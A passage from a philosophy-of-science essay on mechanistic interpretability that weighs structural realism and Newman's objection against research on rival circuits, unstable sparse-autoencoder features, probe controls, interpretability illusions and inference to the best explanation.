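The objection seems largely right for an account that is adequate under every intervention at its level, but nobody has such an account of a large model. Researchers test only a small sample of interventions, so the structural realist can still offer a reason to expect the untested ones to turn out as predicted, which is that the account has captured how the network's steps depend on one another.

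### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman found a more basic problem in Bertrand Russell's version of structural realism. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. When we hear notes of different pitch, for example, we can infer that their causes form a series of some kind, but not what those causes are like in themselves.

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) defines two collections as having the same structure if we can pair off their members so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances.

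Suppose Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Cas, Cas knows Dee, Dee knows Ann, and nobody knows the person opposite. These four people form a ring. A cup, a shoe, a key and a stamp also form a ring if we define a relation that holds between cup and shoe, shoe and key, key and stamp, and stamp and cup, and between no other pair. We can define such a relation for any four things, so saying that they form a ring under *some* relation tells us only that there are four of them. If Russell was right that we know only structure, then we know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

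Excluding relations that are mere lists of pairs doesn't help much. Newman shows that once the objects have names, we can build the structure we want from a genuine but trivial relation, such as having names from different alphabets. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman later concluded that Russell's realism collapses into empiricism, since any two theories with the same observable consequences would be equally true.

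A claim about a network can be empty in the same way. Researchers can match almost any algorithm to almost any network if there is no limit on how they translate the network's states into the algorithm's steps, so they learn very little from the fact that *some* translation works.

Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, replies on Russell's behalf that Newman never shows structural claims to be uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for. But interpretability researchers can use a remedy that Newman himself offered. He wrote that structural claims are informative when they concern a definite relation that we already understand. For example, it is informative to say that four people form a ring if the relation is acquaintance. This remedy was awkward for Russell, who would have had to admit direct knowledge of some relation in the unperceived world. Interpretability researchers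 already understand the relation they study, which is dependence between activations. One activation depends on another if changing the second changes the first, and researchers can test this by making the change.

This settles how activations depend on one another, but not which combinations of activations count as the variables of an algorithm. Researchers have to limit the translation themselves, perhaps by allowing only rotations and groups that don't overlap. The website Geometry Matters describes a proposal by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse that could justify such limits: the more complex the interpretation someone needs in order to find a pattern, the less real the pattern is likely to be. This gives researchers a good reason to distrust a perfect match that relies on an elaborate translation, because the structure they attribute to the network may come from the translation. It doesn't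 determine where to set the limit, though, and a network might use variables that no simple translation would find.

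## Do the tests single out one circuit?

Structural realists and empiricists can both accept several accounts of one network, as long as the accounts agree on how its steps depend on one another. The standard tests would have a more serious problem if they also passed accounts that disagree about these dependencies. Researchers who report the first circuit that passes cannot know whether others would pass too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this as a common gap in the field, where the evidence shows that a circuit can cause a behaviour but researchers conclude that it is *the* circuit for that behaviour.

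### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues studied networks so small that they could try nearly every candidate. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every possible part of the network with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without a mistake. Then they looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that each gate's value followed from the gates before it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such readings.

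There are so many readings partly because researchers have to choose which activations count as false and which as true. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as true, and AND if only 2 does. The rest of the circuit rules out some of these choices, but often not all of them.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry its intermediate values. They tried only two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed for a network of this depth. Both had placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

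Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The counts of circuits and readings are too low because the search had to skip the largest circuits.

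The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, though only up to four gates. This gives realists some hope, because a language model learns a vast number of tasks and may have little capacity to spare. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues could not search the earlier layers, but any valid circuit there could continue into each of the 3,209, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

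The 85 XOR circuits are compatible if each is only claimed to be able to compute XOR on its own, but they conflict if each is claimed to be the part that the network relies on. The tests were also fairly weak, because running a circuit alone checks only its outputs, and interchange intervention accuracy compares only final answers. The results show that these tests can't single out one circuit, but a stricter test might eliminate many of the candidates.

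### A translation that can match anything

Matching an algorithm to a network becomes much easier if there is no limit on how researchers translate the network's states into the algorithm's. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, at least for interventions that insert values the network produces on some input. The proof needs five assumptions:

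- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the assumptions about what information each layer keeps and what outputs it can lead to. If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough translation can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and output activations that make the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The match is then perfect even though the translation, not the network, has run the algorithm. This is a precise form of Newman's objection to structural realism.

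The theorem does not prove that anyone could learn such a translation from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the answer accordingly. They trained a small reversible neural network to translate a middle layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swapped some coordinates between sentences, translated back, and ran the rest of the model. The models' outputs matched the algorithm's perfectly, even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

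When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, which are essentially rotations, the score rose roughly as the model learned the task during training. This suggests that linear translations pick up something about the model. Sutter and colleagues find the idea attractive but say they cannot justify it formally, and even a linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. Allowing only linear translations would also exclude variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that networks have such variables.

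The non-linear translation did badly on a better check, which used test sentences containing names it had not seen in training. A translation that captured how a model handles names should not depend on the particular names, so this failure is a good reason to reject the non-linear one.

### Networks that compensate for damage

In language models, ablating one part can change what the others do. In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup heads changed their behaviour when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the damage from ablating that layer. The damage should be at least as large as the contribution, since later layers also lose whatever they took from the ablated layer,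 but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less.

The compensation is only partial, as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also reports for single attention heads in a Pythia model on a million tokens of ordinary text. But it still makes ablation hard to interpret, because removing a part that matters a great deal in normal use may have little effect. Joshi and colleagues point out that anyone who swaps activations to find a circuit assumes that the circuit includes every causal route to the behaviour, and that the swap does not activate a dormant route. Researchers seldom state either assumption.

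### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that rival circuits operate side by side even in an undamaged model. They searched GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges, the connections that carry one part's output to another, for circuits that complete the sentences about Mary and John. After finding circuit A, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges and found circuit B. A has 1,158 edges and B has 1,289, but they share only 96. With every other edge silenced, each circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one every time. For eight other tasks, Chen and colleagues found pairs of accurate circuits that overlap by 5% to 11%.

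If A and B were separate routes to the answer, the model should still do the task when one is removed. But when the researchers silenced A and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of B's edges remained. Silencing B had the same effect. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or silencing so many edges at once may disrupt the rest of the model. The search method also made this result more likely, because it looked for circuits whose removal stops the model from doing the task.

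The circuits also have more in common than Chen and colleagues allow. In 20 searches that penalised overlap, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, when almost certainly none would have done so by chance. With only those 11 edges, the model ranks the right name above the wrong one more than 90% of the time, and with just three of them it does so 86.7% of the time. When the researchers excluded those three edges, the search no longer found a good circuit for the task.

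Chen and colleagues reply that the search did find good circuits without the three edges when it handled each order of the names separately. But that task is easier. If the names always come in the same order, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

The three edges run from the input to an early layer, from there to one attention head, and from the head to the output. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, this head is one of the two that normally make the correct answer less likely. The three edges don't carry the signals that usually direct the head's attention, so in isolation it may attend about equally to the whole sentence and lower each name's score once for every time the name occurs. That would lower the repeated name's score twice and leave the other name, which is the correct answer, ahead. If so,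 the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model does not use.

In the full model, removing any one of these three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing edges one at a time would therefore not have revealed how much they matter.

Silencing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit works, which can distort the test results. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard tests can rank one circuit above another of the same size, even when the lower-ranked one reproduces the model's behaviour better.

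A more demanding goal does reduce the variation among circuits. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the model's scores for every possible next token. Across repeated searches, the circuits that only had to choose the right name shared 35 of the 644 edges that appeared in any of them. The circuits that had to match every score shared 226 of 787.

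### Different circuits, same computation?

Two studies from 2026 tried to find out whether circuits with different edges also work differently, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and the model should continue with the sixth. The researchers sorted words into four sets by how common they are and added a fifth, mixed set. They ran the same circuit search three times on each set in each model, using one setting per model, which produced 75 circuits.

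In the largest model, circuits for different sets shared on average only 37% of their edges. Circuits from repeated searches on the *same* set overlapped by only 38%, so most of the variation came from the search rather than from the model handling rare and common words differently.

The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Edges that the search selected for only one set helped on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on that one. In all but the smallest model, the edges found for at least three of the five sets performed nearly as well as a full circuit. Makou and colleagues then swapped the whole model's internal state at the last word between inputs from different groups. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two inputs came from the same group. This result is the strongest evidence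 in the study because it does not depend on any circuit search.

They also checked that their method can detect different mechanisms. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and giving a memorised answer. In six models, they confirmed with separate ablations that the rules relied on different parts of the model. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

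In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts who made different but reasonable choices would report the same thing about a model. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems reach decisions, and a circuit might serve as evidence. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits that complete the sentences about Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of published search methods, ablation methods, measures of success and other settings. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about the circuit's size and the layers it mainly uses.

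Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met the threshold. Two of these combinations, picked at random, led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits were right about the same sentences. They agreed on 60% of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

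The conflict between the studies is smaller than it looks. Makou and colleagues varied only the words and kept the search method fixed, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied almost everything, and a third of the circuits had just ten edges. Circuits that small chose the right name about half the time, as random guessing would. Two sets of random guesses also have a kappa near zero, so a near-zero kappa between such circuits doesn't show that they use different mechanisms.

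Mahale's larger circuits were right up to 95% of the time, and pairs of them agreed on up to 92% of sentences. Makou and colleagues report similar agreement, 78% to 93%, in their four larger models. Neither agreement rate is good evidence that two circuits work alike, because two circuits that are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on 90.5% of sentences. The same calculation for Makou and colleagues' circuits, which were right 88% to 96% of the time, gives about 79% to 92%. Their case for a shared mechanism therefore depends on the transfer tests and the swapped internal states, which Mahale did not try.

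Much of the disagreement between Mahale's statements also concerns how much of the model to include. Among circuits of the same size, the statement differs in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. A mechanism can span early and late layers, and a small circuit may capture only its last steps. Still, 27% is a lot for an analyst who wants to tell a regulator where a model makes its decision. The natural next experiment would be to run Makou and colleagues' transfer tests on only Mahale's accurate circuits.

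### Many ways to tip the balance

The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a language model that answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* that takes two steps to solve. Without a particular set of 18 neurons, the model answers "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such an effect needs and whether other neurons could produce it.

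Yavuz tested three smaller models on up to 11 two-step questions each, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" This made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

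In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong preference after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is tentative.

These subsets are probably not rival mechanisms. The summed effects of single neurons predicted a subset's effect fairly well, which suggests that the neurons act like weights on a scale. Different handfuls of weights can tip a scale in the same way, especially if it is nearly balanced. The group's effect carried over to other phrasings of the same question but was much weaker on different questions.

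An earlier experiment in the same study shows how ablation can mislead. Setting 12 neurons in a small model to zero reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%, which made them look important for recalling capitals. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons were about equally active on every question, so the model depended on their signal, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about any particular city.

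### Rivals that can both be true

If a language model has two working routes to an answer, a researcher who has found only one has a true but incomplete account. Similarly, if an aeroplane can fly on either of its two engines, it is true that the left one can keep it in the air, but false that only the left one matters. A second route is therefore no problem for realists, as long as they look for it before calling the model safe once the first is removed.

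Other rival accounts cannot both be true, such as the two algorithms for XOR when both are meant to describe the same steps in one network. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, part of an online guide to grading claims about mechanisms, gives an example from a model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The model might track which variable name belongs in which place, or it might copy whatever stands a fixed distance back. Swapping activations gave results that fit both accounts. The guide recommends listing the accounts, calling the claim underdetermined, and testing prompts with the variable names in a different order, where the accounts predict different outputs. If two accounts are equivalent, the guide treats them as one claim in two notations.

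### Temporary and permanent ties

Philosophers disagree about how often such ties are permanent. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that nobody can tell from today's evidence whether two theories will always fit the evidence equally well, because the background assumptions used to derive predictions and the instruments used to make observations both change. Kyle Stanford has replied that temporary ties are troubling enough if they keep recurring, particularly when the rival is a theory nobody has thought of yet.

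Laudan and Leplin's point is especially strong for neural networks. Physicists may wait decades for an instrument that can distinguish two theories, but researchers with a network's weights can already carry out any intervention they can describe. If two accounts predict different results for even one intervention, the tie between them is temporary. Most of the ties in this section appear to be temporary, since the researchers used only a few tests. Méloux and colleagues compare the problem to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which seem to describe different basic quantities but make identical predictions. A tie like that would be permanent, though a structural realist would doubt that the two versions really disagree.

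A temporary tie between accounts can still last a long time. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to test. Stanford's worry also applies, because researchers can design experiments to separate only the accounts they have thought of.

Makou and colleagues say that only ablating several circuits together would show whether a model has independent routes. For circuits A and B in GPT-2, researchers could leave the 96 shared edges intact and silence the remaining edges of A, then those of B, then both, while measuring how much each circuit contributes to the answer. Replacing the silenced values with ones from other sentences would be best, because this should disrupt the model less than using zeros.

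| What the model does | Without A's own edges | Without B's own edges | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both routes, and either is enough | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Uses A and keeps B as a backup | Succeeds, and B contributes more | Succeeds | Fails |
| Uses A, while B works only in isolation | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Needs only the shared edges | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

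Real results would probably be less tidy, since other parts of the model might compensate too. A second experiment could test the circuits without removing anything. It would give A the values from a sentence where the answer is "Anna" and B the values from one where it is "Mary", then check which name the model assigns a higher probability.

Neither experiment would help decide between two accounts that name the same parts but give them different roles, as in the Python example. In such cases, the researcher has to find an input or a swap for which the two accounts predict different results.

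## Are features real parts of the network?

Rival circuits are built from parts that everyone agrees exist, such as attention heads and the connections between them. Features are more doubtful, because a sparse autoencoder always returns some directions, and researchers can usually label many of them. A realist who calls a feature a working part of the network has to show that independent methods find it, that the network uses it in its computation, and that it isn't an artefact of the tool that found it.

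### Autoencoders that disagree

The easiest way to check whether features exist independently of the autoencoder that finds them is to train the same kind of autoencoder twice with different seeds. The seed determines the random numbers that training starts from. If the features are real parts of the network, changing the seed shouldn't much change which features the autoencoder finds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Only 42% of the features were shared. In the larger Llama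 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30% were shared.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted fairly well where it would be active. The feature paired with it in another run responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

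Changing an autoencoder's size changes its features too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared two autoencoders for GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. The larger autoencoder had 657 features with no close match in the smaller one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed.

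Other features in large autoencoders are combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to be active. Training rewards an autoencoder for keeping few features active, so a large one may learn the nine combinations even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

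Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that responded to scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. They doubt that any size of autoencoder yields a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task.

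A realist can reply that real things often have parts, and that a molecule is no less real for being made of atoms. That seems right, but the realist still has to show that the network treats Einstein as a unit. The autoencoder might have combined the parts because doing so reduces the number of active features, and its reconstructions would be just as good either way.

### What recurs from run to run

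Later work gives the realist more evidence. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About half appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. Removing a set of stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings of words more than three times as often as descriptions of the stable ones.

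Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but those from one run spanned much the same region of activation space as those from another, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Every run recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs recovered roughly the same plane.

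A structural realist would expect this result, since all the runs share the plane and the directions within it are only coordinates. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that other unstable features may have a different origin. About 8% of features were still unstable even after 10 billion tokens of training.

Standard performance scores do not show whether features are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data. One type of autoencoder, trained on 5 million tokens, preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as a version trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched that version's. When it was trained on 50 million tokens, 29% did.

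In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to make features more consistent across training runs. An ordinary autoencoder computes its code for each input in a single step, whereas their method searches for the best sparse code for each input separately. It also penalises features that are active together and nearly identical. Across two image models and two language models, the average similarity between matched features from different runs was 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them.

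In artificial data with known features, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how consistent a method's features were and how well it recovered the true ones. They accept that consistency alone doesn't establish recovery. A method that always returned the network's individual neurons would be perfectly consistent, whether or not neurons were the right units.

Their method also divides some topics differently from older methods. In Pythia 160M, an ordinary autoencoder had one feature for baseball, whereas theirs had several, for things like team names, pitching and field positions. Agreement between runs of a single method is therefore weaker evidence than the realist needs. The realist would have much stronger evidence if methods with different assumptions found the same features.

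### Does the network use what researchers find?

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict both those labels and a real property, such as part of speech. The network had no reason to represent the random labels, so a probe that predicted them must have memorised them. Some probes commonly used at the time did almost as well on the random labels as on the real property.

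Passing this control shows that a property is easy to read from the activations, but the network might still ignore it. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by removing it. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. Then they measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of this drop in performance. Méloux and colleagues cite another study from that year, in which probes detected properties that a network had inherited from its word embeddings (the vectors that represent each word at the input) but did not use.

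To test whether a model uses an autoencoder feature, researchers often set that feature to zero in the reconstruction, feed the result back into the model and measure how much worse the model performs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this test can select the wrong features. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features it ranked as most important had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

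This happens because language models produce a few enormous activations. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of all variation. An autoencoder could rebuild this direction with one feature that points along it, or with dozens that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Most runs used dozens, and the features differed from run to run.

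Zeroing one of these features disrupts the cancellation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a feature's contribution perpendicular to the dominant direction, and this alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The test seems to have measured mainly how fragile the autoencoder's reconstruction was, rather than how much the language model relied on the feature.

They fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The new top features were also more useful for changing the models' behaviour. Swapping the values of five features between sentences made Pythia 1.4B switch correctly between "is" and "are" 37.5% of the time, up from 0%, but success reached only 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

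This helps the realist case because it removes an apparent conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter most. The correction made little difference to the rest of the dictionary, where 44% to 68% of features had a match.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A test that is too easy to pass can also make an artefact look like a discovery. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which of the marked words in other text activated it. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores did fall close to chance when the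 researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, so the test did not give high scores to everything.

A random network still responds in similar ways to repeated uses of a word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Paris", and someone can describe it accurately. The feature reflects the text, not anything the network has learned. Consistent with this, features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while in trained networks the features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Training appears to add something that the score doesn't measure.

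Reproducibility is a better test here. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the feature descriptions could still score highly, but few features recurred across runs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with the autoencoders themselves. When researchers kept the feature directions close to their random starting points, the autoencoders still scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

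Méloux and colleagues turn their suggested comparison with randomised copies into a significance test. If *n* of *B* copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

A small value means that a network with random weights would rarely produce such a good result. It therefore counts against the null hypothesis that the explanation reflects only random computation.

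Two experiments compared probes on BERT with probes on 20 randomised copies of the model. In the first, probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than the probes on the copies. In the second, which tested parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies. In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. Probes on its final layers did better than probes on copies that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above.

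The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. If one copy matches BERT, the p-value rises to 9.5%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. BERT's advantage over the copies also clearly grew in the later layers, so it might be significant in a test with more copies.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

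Interventions seem to offer the most direct evidence that a network uses a feature, and Hacking's argument that we should believe in what we can manipulate gives this evidence extra weight. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing activations along a single direction can have the intended effect through a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One of its layers contains two values, *x* and *y*. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but nothing later in the model reads it. Later parts read *y*, but it is 0 for both sentences. The information about the city travels by another route, which contributes 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. The model adds 3*y* to this contribution and answers "Paris" if the total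 is positive and "Rome" if it is negative.

A researcher now tests the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The layer's value along *v* is 1/√2 for the Eiffel Tower and −1/√2 for the Colosseum, a difference of √2. To give the Colosseum sentence the Eiffel Tower's value, the researcher adds this difference along *v*:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

Now *y* is 1, so the total is −1 + 3 = 2 and the model answers "Paris".

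| What the researcher replaces in the Colosseum sentence | (*x*, *y*) afterwards | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| *x* only | (1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| *y* only | (−1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| The whole layer | (1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| The value along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 2 | Paris |

The diagonal appears to carry the city, but it combines two values. One differs between the sentences but has no effect on the answer. The other could affect the answer but is the same in both sentences. In ordinary use, this layer contributes nothing to the answer.

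Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction step by step until swapping values along it has the desired effect. The search found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although that layer plays a negligible role in Wang and colleagues' analysis. When Makelov and colleagues used the known circuit to choose a different place to search, the same method found a direction for the positions that passed further checks, and they don't reject the method altogether.

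They think a similar effect explains a puzzle about editing facts. Other researchers had found that a small change to a layer's weights can make a model give a new answer to a factual question, even if the old fact doesn't seem to be stored in that layer. The edit may work by creating a new route to the answer.

### Two standards for one intervention

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who included developers of the search method, argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. In their view, an explanation is worth keeping if it lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour.

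The toy layer lends this reply some support. We could describe the layer by its diagonals, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, instead of by *x* and *y*. Each diagonal carries the city and can affect the answer, but on ordinary sentences their effects cancel. This description is only a rotation of the first, so we can't show from the activations alone that it is wrong.

Makelov and colleagues recognise that the two descriptions are equivalent. But they object that almost every MLP layer between two parts that communicate a feature would probably contain such a pair, and they find it implausible that so many layers represent a feature twice only to cancel it out.

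Makelov and colleagues hold that an intervention should succeed if and only if the direction represents the concept in a way that is faithful to the model's own computation, including what the model computes without intervention. Wu and colleagues instead judge the explanation by its success under intervention, a standard that a direction can meet without being faithful in this sense.

An empiricist doesn't have to side with Wu and colleagues, though, because the simple explanation of the toy layer also makes a false prediction. If the value along the diagonal determined the city, replacing the whole layer would change the answer, since that replaces this value too, but the answer stays the same. Adding the second diagonal could rescue the explanation, but it would then imply that the layer as a whole makes no difference on these sentences, which is what Makelov and colleagues say.

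Much of the dispute is therefore about which interventions an explanation has to predict. If both sides agree that these include replacing the whole layer, they disagree about little except whether a cancelling pair counts as two features or none.

### What would settle the question

In their survey, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the presence of information in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require researchers to intervene on the feature and measure how behaviour changes. They consider it established that recovered features help with detection and intervention in particular settings, and that an accurate verbal description of a feature doesn't show that the network uses it. They also list limitations of sparse dictionary learning, the family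 of methods that includes autoencoders, among the field's open problems, as Sharkey and colleagues did in their 2025 survey.

In a more decisive experiment, researchers could take a passage about pitching and replace the "pitching" feature with the "team names" feature, while keeping the activations equally far along the broad "baseball" direction. The activations in later layers should hardly change if those layers use only the broad feature, but should change in ways that match text about teams if they use the finer features. The network might use both, so the researchers could also vary the broad feature while holding the differences between the finer ones fixed.

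Randomised copies of the network would serve as a control, and replacing the whole layer would help rule out dormant pathways. If different types of autoencoder and methods that divide up the weights instead identified the same units in many such experiments, the realist would have a strong case that those units are parts of the network. But if the broad and fine descriptions predicted every result equally well, the realist would have no grounds for saying that one of them lists the network's real parts.

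## Can the best explanation be chosen when rivals fit equally well?

When two accounts of a network fit every experiment so far, anyone who wants to believe one of them needs either a new experiment or some other reason to prefer it. Realists usually rely on inference to the best explanation, which for a network has this form:

1. A network shows certain behaviour and activations.
2. Circuit A, if the network used it, would explain them.
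3. No rival that anyone has proposed would explain them as well.
4. So the network probably uses circuit A.

The philosopher Peter Lipton, who defended this kind of argument in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), pointed out that "best" can mean either the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable one, or the loveliest, which would give us the most understanding if it were true. Molière's doctors explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which is likely but not at all lovely. A conspiracy theory can be lovely, because it would explain so much, and still be very unlikely.

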